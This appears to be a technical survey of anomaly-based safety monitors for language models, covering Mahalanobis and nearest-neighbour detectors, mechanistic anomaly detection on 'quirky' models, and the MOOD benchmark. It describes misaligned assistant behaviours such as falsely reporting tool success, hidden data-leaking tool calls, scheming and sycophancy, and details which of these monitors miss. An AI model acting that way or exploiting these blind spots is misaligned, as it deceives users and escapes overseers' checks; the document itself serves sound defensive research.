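Each layer of a language model computes a vector for every token in a text, using the previous layer's vectors for that token and others. The vector for "bank" therefore differs between a text about rivers and a text about loans. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations.

To compare texts of different lengths, a monitor needs a single vector for each text, known as an embedding. One simple method is to average the vectors $h_i$ of the text's $L$ tokens at one layer:

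$$z=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}h_i$$

If a text has two tokens with the vectors (1, 3) and (3, 5), averaging them gives the embedding (2, 4). Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Averaging dilutes the effect of a short odd passage, as it does with perplexity.

Some detectors use the vector of a single token instead, such as a marker at the start of the text. Others use a separate encoder, a model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. An encoder takes extra computation, but it works even when the operator cannot read the monitored model's activations.

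### Mahalanobis distance

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the reference embeddings and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding $x$ is

$$\mathrm{MD}(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Taking the square root would not change the ranking, so researchers often leave it out.

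For example, suppose that embeddings have two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the two have a correlation of 0.8. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean on a ruler. The formula gives

$$\mathrm{MD}(1,1)=\frac{1-0.8-0.8+1}{0.36}\approx 1.1\qquad\qquad \mathrm{MD}(1,-1)=\frac{1+0.8+0.8+1}{0.36}=10$$

The second point is much more unusual because the two numbers normally move together, and here they have opposite signs.

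Mahalanobis distance is also a density score. If the reference embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, the density at $x$ satisfies

$$-\ln p(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{MD}(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma|+\tfrac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

Only the first term depends on $x$, so a larger distance always means a lower density. In the example, the density at (1, 1) is $e^{(10-1.1)/2}$ (about 85) times the density at (1, −1).

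Stretching or rotating all the embeddings doesn't change their Mahalanobis distances, because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ change to match, but a nonlinear transformation can still change how the embeddings rank by distance. Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data. With 1,024 numbers per embedding, the matrix has about 525,000 distinct entries, and if there are fewer reference texts than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

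### Subtracting a background distance

Some directions vary in all text and say little about whether a text belongs to the reference data. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad background collection:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(x)=\mathrm{MD}(x)-\mathrm{MD}_0(x)$$

Here $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the squared distance under the background's own mean and covariance. Half the relative distance equals the log-likelihood ratio between the two Gaussians, apart from a constant. Suppose the background in the earlier example has mean (2, −2), a variance of 4 in both directions and no correlation.

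| Point | Distance from reference | Distance from background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 2.5 | −1.4 |
| (1, −1) | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| (3, 3) | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

The last two points are equally far from the reference data, but (1, −1) looks like general text and (3, 3) is unlikely under both Gaussians. The relative distance therefore ranks (1, −1) as the more anomalous. The likelihood ratio has the same weakness with optimised suffixes.

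In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), Jie Ren and colleagues at Google applied relative distance to text generation. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. To score inputs, they fitted one Gaussian to embeddings of the BBC articles and a background Gaussian to embeddings of text from a large web crawl. To score outputs, they fitted one Gaussian to embeddings of the BBC summaries and a background Gaussian to embeddings of the model's own summaries of web text, so they needed no human summaries of web pages. Each Gaussian used 10,000 texts. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing other collections from unseen BBC articles.

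| Anomalous data | Perplexity of summary | Article, plain distance | Article, relative | Summary, plain distance | Summary, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* news | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| News from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
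| Chat messages | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

An AUROC of 0.424 means the model's summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles had lower perplexity, more often than not, than its summaries of the BBC articles it was trained to summarize. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this may be easy to predict, but its embedding should be far from those of real summaries. Subtracting the background helped most with the embeddings of news articles, where plain distance was weakest.

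The group also trained an English–French translation model and tested it on nine other text collections. Perplexity gave AUROCs between 0.343 and 0.657. The relative distance of the input gave AUROCs between 0.798 and 0.969 on eight of the nine, but only 0.389 on legal texts. Nearly half of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in the training data, more than for any other collection. Failing to flag these texts did little harm, because the model translated them well.

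Distance and perplexity measured different things. People rated summaries, and their ratings were compared with each score using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On BBC articles, $\tau$ between low perplexity and high ratings was 0.256, while relative distance had almost no relation to quality (0.053). On chat messages, the value for perplexity was only 0.068. With all collections mixed together, $\tau$ was 0.300 for perplexity alone, 0.385 for the relative distance of the summary, and 0.415 for the sum of their percentile ranks. Distance can indicate whether a text is unfamiliar, and perplexity can then help to predict quality among familiar texts.

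### When the reference data form several clusters

Ordinary traffic may form several clusters, which a single Gaussian can't represent because it has only one peak. Suppose half of the reference embeddings lie around −5 and half around 5 on some axis, each with a variance of 1. Together they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. A new text at 0 gets a squared distance of zero, the most normal score possible, although almost no reference text is near it. A text at the centre of either cluster gets a less normal score of 25/26, or about 0.96.

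Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) raise this objection to using Mahalanobis distance on text generators. For classifiers, fitting one Gaussian to each class avoids part of the problem, but translation and conversation have no obvious classes. Plots of embeddings from translation models did show several clusters. Their paper, *RAINPROOF*, compares the distance with its own score, which uses only the model's next-token probabilities and measures how far they are on average from a uniform distribution.

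| Shift | Mahalanobis distance | Next-token score |
|---|---|---|
| Related language, such as Catalan for a Spanish model | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Medical or parliamentary text | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Other kinds of conversation | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The AUROCs suggest that the clusters are a moderate handicap. Distance did worse on BLOOMZ, a multilingual model for which German was the unfamiliar language. Its AUROC there was 0.66, still higher than the next-token score's 0.58.

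Darrin and colleagues also measured how filtering affected translation quality, using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. At a threshold that rejected 20% of normal inputs, Mahalanobis distance rejected 63% of the medical and parliamentary texts. The average BLEU was 43.1 for the texts it kept and 43.3 for all of these texts before filtering, so the model had translated the rejected texts about as well, on average, as the kept ones.

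Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance from a new text to its $k$-th closest reference text, so they don't assume a single peak. In the example, the text at 0 would look unusual because its neighbours are about five units away.

### Pretrained models separate datasets

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used both kinds of distance on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They compared the original pretrained model with versions fine-tuned to classify the reference data. These are the AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance, measured to the nearest class mean:

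| Reference data | Anomalous data | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews | 0.990 | 0.961 |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| Some topics in a news collection | Other topics in the same collection | 0.550 | 0.877 |

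The pretrained model separated different datasets almost perfectly but was close to chance when both halves came from the same dataset. Nearest neighbours did better in the last row, with 0.816 for the pretrained model and 0.925 for the fine-tuned one. Uppaal and colleagues explain that pretraining places each domain in its own cluster. Fine-tuning then splits the reference cluster into one cluster per class, and anomalous texts end up between them. Fine-tuning sharpens topic differences within a dataset but weakens differences between datasets.

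Distance measures may work better on embeddings from later language models. *Trust The Typical* cites a 2023 study by Bo Liu and colleagues that found embeddings from large language models spread out more evenly than those of earlier models, which crowded into a narrow cone. But a distance could still reflect a text's source more than what the text asks for. This is especially likely in tests of safety monitors, because researchers often take safe texts from one dataset and harmful texts from another.

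### Density around safe prompts

*Trust The Typical*, from February 2026, applies a nearest-neighbour approach to safety. Its method, T3, converts each text into a vector of length 1 with each of three encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2. For each encoder, T3 computes four features from balls around the texts. A ball around a reference text extends to its $k$-th nearest reference text, and a ball around a new text extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other texts under test.

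- Precision is 1 if the new text lies inside any reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new text, divided by $k$ times the number of reference texts.
- Recall (here a feature, not a detection rate) is the share of reference texts inside the new text's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.

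In a simple example with $k=1$, embeddings are points on a line and the reference texts are at 0, 1, 2 and 4. The ball around 4 has a radius of 2 and the others have a radius of 1. A new text at 3.5 lies only in the ball around 4, so its precision is 1 and its density is 0.25. A new text at 9 scores zero on both.

The four features from three encoders give 12 numbers per text. T3 fits a model to the numbers from safe texts only. The model is either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data. The main experiments used about 40,000 safe prompts from collections of chatbot instructions and conversations.

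The paper defines the error rate it reports for each test as the share of safe prompts flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones. Its figures better fit the reverse definition, which is the share of harmful texts missed at a threshold that passes 95% of safe ones. In a test with 46 jailbreaks and 250 safe prompts, the rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In another test, with 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones, it is 22.17%, or 133 out of 600. The table below gives the results for the support vector version, and its last column gives the lowest error rate among the guard models and commercial moderation services in the same comparison.

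| Harmful texts | T3, AUROC | T3, error rate | Best guard or service, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive posts | 0.994 | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 0.991 | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| HatEval, hate speech | 0.990 | 4.1% | 25.9% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.968 | 16.7% | 51.1% |
| Civil Comments | 0.968 | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| HASOC, hate speech | 0.963 | 18.6% | 40.6% |
| AdvBench, harmful requests | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% |
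| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 73.8% |

If the reported rates are miss rates, T3 detects 98% of OffensEval texts at a 5% false-positive rate but only 12% of BeaverTails texts. It performs much better on hate speech and toxic comments than on most collections of harmful requests.

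Plain Mahalanobis distance did worse on the same data. On AdvBench its AUROC was 0.27, so the harmful requests usually lay closer to the centre of the safe data than safe prompts did. As in Choi and colleagues' Gaussian example, the safe data lie away from the centre, with 10,000 safe embeddings forming a thin shell around the mean. A text near the centre is therefore unusual, but its Mahalanobis distance is small, so it is scored as normal.

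The recall and coverage features depend on which other texts T3 scores in the same batch. In the example on a line, if T3 scores the new text at 9 together with others at 3.5 and 10, its nearest neighbour in the batch is one unit away, so its ball contains no reference text and both features are 0. Without the similar anomaly at 10, the nearest neighbour is 5.5 units away and the ball reaches the reference text at 4. Recall then rises to 0.25 and coverage to 1, which makes the text at 9 look more normal even though only the rest of the batch has changed.

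In the experiments, hundreds or thousands of harmful texts from one benchmark could reveal each other in this way, but an attack in real traffic may be the only one of its kind in a batch. Without recall and coverage, the error rates in four tests rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. A service that scores prompts as they arrive would probably have error rates closer to the higher range.

The choice of encoder also matters more than the paper suggests. In the paper's tests, T3's error rate on OffensEval rose from 2% to 41% with a larger embedding model of 4 billion parameters, and to 40% with one of 8 billion.

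T3 runs quickly. Checking a batch of 64 finished answers took about 150 milliseconds on an Nvidia H200 processor. Checking answers every 20 tokens during generation added 1.5% to the total time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. T3 can also work with little reference data, reaching AUROCs of about 0.9 with 1,000 safe examples.

### Source or harm?

The safe texts in most of these tests are instructions to a chatbot, while many of the harmful ones are social media posts, so a detector could separate them by type of text without detecting harm. RoBERTa's embeddings already separated ordinary datasets almost perfectly, and T3 uses newer encoders. Harmless posts from the same sites would be a good control, because if T3 flagged them as often as the hateful ones, it would be detecting the source.

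The results fit this concern. T3 does best on offensive posts and worst on BeaverTails and XSTest, which contain requests to a chatbot. Its AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 on prompts in 14 languages from one toxicity benchmark. This consistency could mean that harm looks alike in every language, as the researchers conclude, or that the benchmark differs from the safe data regardless of language.

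Two tests took safe and harmful texts from the same source and gave opposite results. One used hh-rlhf, a collection of paired responses, and treated the response people preferred in each pair as safe and the rejected one as harmful. T3 and every other method scored about 0.5. This is an unfair test of harm detection because the two responses in a pair may differ by a single word and some preferred responses contain lists of profanities.

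The other test used OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse and toxic prompts that they should refuse. T3 learned from 3,500 of the harmless prompts and reached an AUROC of 0.934 on the rest, with an error rate of 25.2%. This is the best evidence that T3 detects more than a prompt's source. The toxic prompts could still differ from the harmless ones in style, and T3 again scored the prompts in batches.

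T3 separated jailbreaks disguised as students' questions from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, but it may have detected the disguise rather than the harmful request. All 46 jailbreaks came from HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as learners' questions, such as a chemistry student asking for an explanation. All the safe prompts came from Dolly, a collection of instructions. Testing T3 on harmless questions in the same learner's style would show which it detects.

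A detector can catch a jailbreak by its format alone. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, then flagged any prompt whose Mahalanobis distance from both groups exceeded a threshold. To test the detector, they disguised 1,050 unsafe prompts using ten jailbreak methods, including role-play templates, ciphers and program code. It caught 95.5% of them, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. These figures imply about 33 false alarms among 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although the threshold would have flagged only 1% of the training prompts.

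The undisguised unsafe prompts counted as normal, so the detector was responding to the disguise rather than the harmful content. Length may have helped, because Yang and colleagues limited the ordinary training prompts to fewer than 100 characters, and many jailbreak templates are much longer. They also trained on 17,176 other jailbreak prompts to push jailbreaks away from ordinary prompts, so the attacks were not entirely unforeseen.

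### Unusual processing behind an ordinary answer

Internal representations may also reveal anomalies that no score on the text can detect. For example, a model might learn to answer some users truthfully and to tell others what they would like to hear. Both policies give the same answer to many questions, so the response looks normal whichever one produced it. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2022, compares the model's internal processing with its processing on trusted examples. It flags large differences without requiring anyone to know what the second policy is or what triggers it.

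Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detection on models with a known second way of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, populations, hemispheres, science, sentiment and similar topics. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The faulty rule sometimes also gives the right answer.

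The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like prompts among hard questions with new names. Earlier versions of the datasets had used only "Alice" and "Bob", so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. Adding names made detection harder or no easier on all but one dataset.

The group tried several kinds of features besides activations:

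- Attribution features estimate how much the choice between "yes" and "no" would change if one part of the network gave an average output instead of its actual one.
- Probe features estimate how much similar interventions would disturb a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a small number of active features from a large set.
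- A normalising flow, here trained on activations instead of images, transforms them into numbers with a known distribution.

They computed scores from the features using Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. The table gives mean AUROCs across datasets, with a dash for combinations that have no reported result.

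| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of features never seen in trusted data | – | 0.737 |
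| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Density | – | 0.581 |
| Activations on true and false statements | Probe for misconceptions | 0.642 | – |
| Answers to rephrased questions | Size of the change | 0.506 | – |

For Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where both policies give the same answer and 0.790 where their answers differ. Detection therefore did not depend on the answer being wrong. This supports the method's central idea, since the answers alone would not have separated the two groups where the policies agree.

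As with the image models, the flow's density did poorly even when its output contained the necessary information. On addition questions, the density gave an AUROC of about 0.49, while Mahalanobis distance on the same flow's output gave 0.999. A simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background, did worse than the plain one in preliminary tests.

Results varied widely between tasks. Averaged across the detectors, Llama's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five kinds of arithmetic, but 0.49 on populations and 0.53 on sentiment, although the model had learned both policies on those two tasks. Mistral's was 0.91 on populations and 0.49 on sentiment. Part of the difficulty came from the data. In the science questions, for example, over 99% of the easy trusted answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard test answers were "false", so normal test questions also looked different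 from the trusted ones.

Combining detectors helped little. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on the same activations, and at 0.99 with those of the autoencoder count. Attribution features were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply adding them to the activations did not improve detection. A detector that could also learn from unlabelled test prompts did better, with a mean AUROC of 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. This detector is suitable when an operator can collect anomalies over time, but not when the first anomaly could do serious harm.

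Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes use would need better detectors and more realistic tests. Even the high scores may overstate how well the detectors recognise a second policy. On modular addition, Mistral barely learned to treat the two groups of names differently, yet the mean AUROC was 0.878. The detectors had little unusual behaviour to find, so they were probably responding to something in the prompts, perhaps the names themselves.

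## Detecting unforeseen kinds of misaligned response

Developers can't label examples of a failure they haven't foreseen, so they need to know how well a guard model detects failures it wasn't trained on. This is hard to test with published guard models, because their training data may already include the failure being tested. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 145 newly written prompts, and all ten did worse on them than on prompts from public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Many of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as business or research, so they may have been harder to classify as well as less similar to the models' training data.

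Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own monitors on data they controlled. Their May 2026 benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), contains a deliberately narrow training set and seven collections of misaligned conversations of kinds that the training set leaves out.

### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

The training set contains safe conversations and unsafe ones of a familiar kind. In a typical unsafe one, a user asks which countries have less intelligent people and the assistant lists national IQ scores. The table shows one conversation from each of the seven held-out collections.

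| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user asks in a letter-shift cipher how to sabotage an airliner's navigation, and the assistant answers |
| Tool-call deception, missing tools | The tool for creating a playlist returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready |
| Tool-call deception, hidden calls | The user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails out the user's profile without mentioning it |
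| Insecure code | The assistant completes a web app with code that lets visitors tamper with the database |
| Scheming | The assistant's visible private notes plan to harm an angry driver, and its reply suggests a walk on the hard shoulder |
| Extreme sycophancy | The user asks about skipping a check on spark plugs, and the assistant praises the user's sharp mind |
| Controlling | The user wants to return an item without a receipt, and the assistant recommends lying and making a scene |

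To check that these failures were new to the monitors, the team had another language model look for conversations that matched a description of each failure. It found matches in 92.8% to 100% of the test conversations. In the guard model's training data, the match rate was below 1% for four kinds, 1.4% for missing tools, 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling answers. The researchers attributed most of the training matches to mistakes by the judging model. They also compared the conversations' lengths and reading levels, which overlapped too much for either to reveal the failures.

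A monitor's result on each collection is its recall at a 1% false-positive rate on familiar safe conversations.

### The detectors

The guard model is a pretrained language model with an added output that classifies the whole conversation as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues used a single classifier for prompts and responses together, partly because an unsafe prompt can still get a safe response. They compared it with several additions:

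- The guard ensemble consists of five guard models, and its score is the highest of the five.
- The perplexity detector, fine-tuned on safe conversations, averages over every token, including the user's.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures distance in the guard model's final-layer activations.
- The instruction-tuned judge is a model trained to follow instructions but not on specialised safety data. It reads a set of written principles and rates how well the conversation complies, from 0 to 100. A separate prompt asks how certain it is.

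To combine a guard model with a detector, the team adds the two scores:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is necessary because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100, while the guard's raw outputs were much smaller. A larger $\lambda$ gives unfamiliarity more influence, but if it is too large, the monitor misses ordinary unsafe conversations because they look familiar. The team chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not lower recall on those conversations.

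Suppose the monitor may not flag either of two safe conversations. Under this rule, the threshold is the higher of their two scores.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined, $\lambda=0$ | Combined, $\lambda=0.1$ | Combined, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, but looks slightly risky | 2 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 62 |
| Safe, on an unusual subject | −5 | 80 | −5 | 3 | 75 |
| Unsafe, familiar kind | 4 | 60 | 4 | 10 | 64 |
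| Misaligned, unforeseen kind | 0 | 90 | 0 | 9 | 90 |

With $\lambda=0$ the threshold is 2, and the monitor catches only the familiar failure. With $\lambda=0.1$ the threshold is 8, and the monitor catches both failures. With $\lambda=1$ the threshold is 75, and the monitor catches only the unforeseen failure. The rule would set $\lambda$ just below 0.45, the value at which the familiar failure would score the same as the safe conversation on an unusual subject.

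The rule uses no examples of the unforeseen failures. To combine the guard with both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, the researchers put the two anomaly scores on a common scale and averaged them before applying the weight.

### Recall on Gemma 2 9B

The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B. The bottom row of the table is the average that Feng and colleagues report.

| Test conversations | Guard | Guard ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
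|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
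| Mean of these seven | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Mean of all eight | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The reported averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, on which every monitor here scores above 90%. On the seven unforeseen kinds alone, the guard model catches 31.3% and the best combination catches 39.2%. Both rates are lower than the reported averages, but the improvement is slightly larger (7.9 points rather than 6.9).

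An average also hides how much the results vary by kind of response. Adding both detectors raises recall on jailbreaks by almost 24 points, which gives an operator good odds of noticing one. The operator would still have almost no chance of noticing that an assistant was leaking user data, and insecure code and both kinds of tool-call deception also remain practically undetected. Recall on hidden tool calls even falls slightly.

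The ranking of the best combinations is uncertain. The team's *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, with entries from May 2026, lists a recall of 17.4% on missing tools for the guard with Mahalanobis distance, compared with 2.7% in the paper. For the guard with both detectors, it lists 6.6%, compared with 0.7% in the paper. The leaderboard figures put the guard with Mahalanobis distance narrowly ahead of the guard with both detectors, at 46.7% against 46.5%. Even at the higher recall figures, the monitor misses more than four in five of these deceptions.

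An appendix to the paper repeats the comparison at other false-positive rates and shows that the benefit of adding a detector depends heavily on the rate chosen. At 0.5%, the guard alone averages 33.7%, and the three combinations average between 34.9% and 36.0%. At 2%, the guard alone averages 44.1%, compared with 48.2% with perplexity, 56.3% with Mahalanobis distance and 50.2% with both. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms therefore gains little from either detector. At 1%, the appendix gives averages of 43.1% for Mahalanobis distance and 44.8% for both, which differ slightly from those in the main results. This is another reason not to read much into gaps of a point or two.

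The main results and the leaderboard list perplexity and Mahalanobis distance only in combination with a guard model, so it is hard to tell how much of the combined recall either would reach alone. The released software, *MOOD Bench*, can run each without the guard. The judge's scores are listed alone and are poor, with its compliance rating averaging 18.2% and its certainty rating 10.3%.

The judge sometimes gave low ratings to safe conversations. If more than 1% of safe conversations receive the worst possible rating, no threshold can flag anything and still keep to a 1% false-positive rate. This may be why the compliance rating had zero recall on every collection with each of the five base models other than Gemma 2 9B. With Gemma 2 9B, it caught 14.7% of the hidden tool calls, more than any combination in the table. Adding the judge's certainty rating to the guard raised the guard's average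 from 38.8% to 41.2%.

### Why the detectors miss tool calls and insecure code

Feng and colleagues examined the surprisal of individual tokens to see what perplexity was detecting. In a sycophantic reply to a user who boasts of 13 murders, surprising tokens appear throughout because nearly every phrase is flattery. In another conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Very few tokens in that response are surprising, so they have little effect on the average.

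Windowed perplexity might do better, but it wouldn't necessarily help detect a false report of success. Once the assistant has written "Great news" after an error message, the rest of the sentence about the finished playlist is easy to predict. Only the first words would be surprising, so even a short window would contain mostly ordinary tokens.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging a probe's scores over tokens can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage in a long prompt, so they designed a probe that uses the highest-scoring token instead. This works for their probe because it was trained to detect a specific kind of request. Flagging responses by their highest token surprisal would pick out rare names as readily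 as lies.

Perplexity made the guard slightly worse at detecting both kinds of tool-call deception, possibly because tool calls follow a rigid format and are easy to predict. A conversation full of them therefore has low perplexity whether or not the assistant is honest. The same threshold applies to all conversations, including free-form ones with much higher perplexity, so a separate threshold for conversations with tools might recover some of the signal.

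Judge models, which assess what a text means, also have trouble detecting false reports of success. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Advani that tested five judge models with five prompting strategies on records of agents' work. No combination reached an AUROC above 0.65.

The ensemble failed because its five guard models gave highly correlated scores and mostly agreed on the unforeseen failures, as had happened with earlier ensembles of image models. It was slightly worse than one guard model on Gemma 2 9B and slightly better on Qwen2.5 7B (33.5% against 32.0%). The scoring rule may also have contributed, because the highest of five scores does not measure disagreement. A response that all five guards score 0.6 ranks above one that a single guard scores 0.5 and the others score 0.1.

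To understand the Mahalanobis detector, Feng and colleagues projected the activations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5 32B, onto the two directions in which the activations varied most. Familiar conversations fell mainly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling answers lay along the same line, so they were not very unusual in the guard model's representation. Insecure code and tool-call deception lay further away. The researchers report that the detector helped most on the collections furthest from the line.

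That holds only for relative improvements. On insecure code, adding the detector to this guard model raised recall from 0.0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase but a gain of only 3.2 points. Recall rose more on sycophancy (6.5 points) and controlling answers (6.2 points), although both lay along the line. The picture explains where the distance adds information that the guard lacks, but not why the distance so rarely passes the threshold on the collections that look strangest.

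Part of the answer is probably that a classifier keeps the information that helps it sort its training examples and may discard the rest. *Position*, a critique of anomaly detection based on supervised classifiers, argues that such a model cannot be expected to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Its example is a classifier for cats and dogs that confidently mislabels an aeroplane. Feng and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that a model can represent different things the same way if their differences didn't matter in training.

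Their own comparison nevertheless favours the classifier. They computed the distance from the activations of either the guard model or the original pretrained model, and for each model they tried the average over tokens, the largest value in each dimension, and the last token alone. The guard model's last token gave the average of 44.8%. The other five versions gave between 39.3% and 40.6%, at most 1.8 points above the guard with no detector. The researchers point out that the guard's safe-or-unsafe output is computed from the last token, so training concentrates the relevant information there. But they compared the versions on the same test collections that supply the final results. A developer facing an unforeseen failure could not choose the best version this way, and might have picked one of the five that hardly help.

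### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues ran the Swahili translations of safe conversations through their other monitors, as well as through the guard model and its combination with perplexity. The training set contains almost no Swahili.

| Monitor, Gemma 2 9B | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard ensemble | 0.0% |
| Guard + judge's certainty | 1.1% |
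| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard + perplexity + Mahalanobis | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The combination with the highest average recall in the paper would therefore block or escalate almost every Swahili speaker's conversation. Perplexity is much less affected, probably because Gemma 2's pretraining data included some Swahili, so the model can still predict it moderately well. The result also supports the less favorable explanation of the steady multilingual scores in *Trust The Typical*, that toxic prompts in other languages may stand out partly because they are unlike the safe data.

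Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian reduced the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. So few examples can have a large effect because they increase the variance in directions where Swahili differs from English. Suppose the Gaussian is fitted to 10,000 English conversations with a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units from the mean in that direction. Their squared distance divided by the variance is 10,000. Including 20 of them barely moves the mean but raises the variance to about 21, so that ratio drops to about 480.

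Retraining a guard model would need labelled data and far more computation than this remedy. But the remaining 7.6% is well above the intended 1%, and someone has to notice each new kind of harmless traffic before adding it. A wider Gaussian also makes the detector less sensitive to everything else in the same direction. The unchanged recall was measured on the original test collections, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would still detect a misaligned answer in Swahili.

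### Larger models and more varied training data

The team repeated the experiments with three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, and three of Gemma 2. The table gives the average recall over all eight collections.

| Base model | Guard | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 32.1% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 35.4% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
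| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 41.4% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
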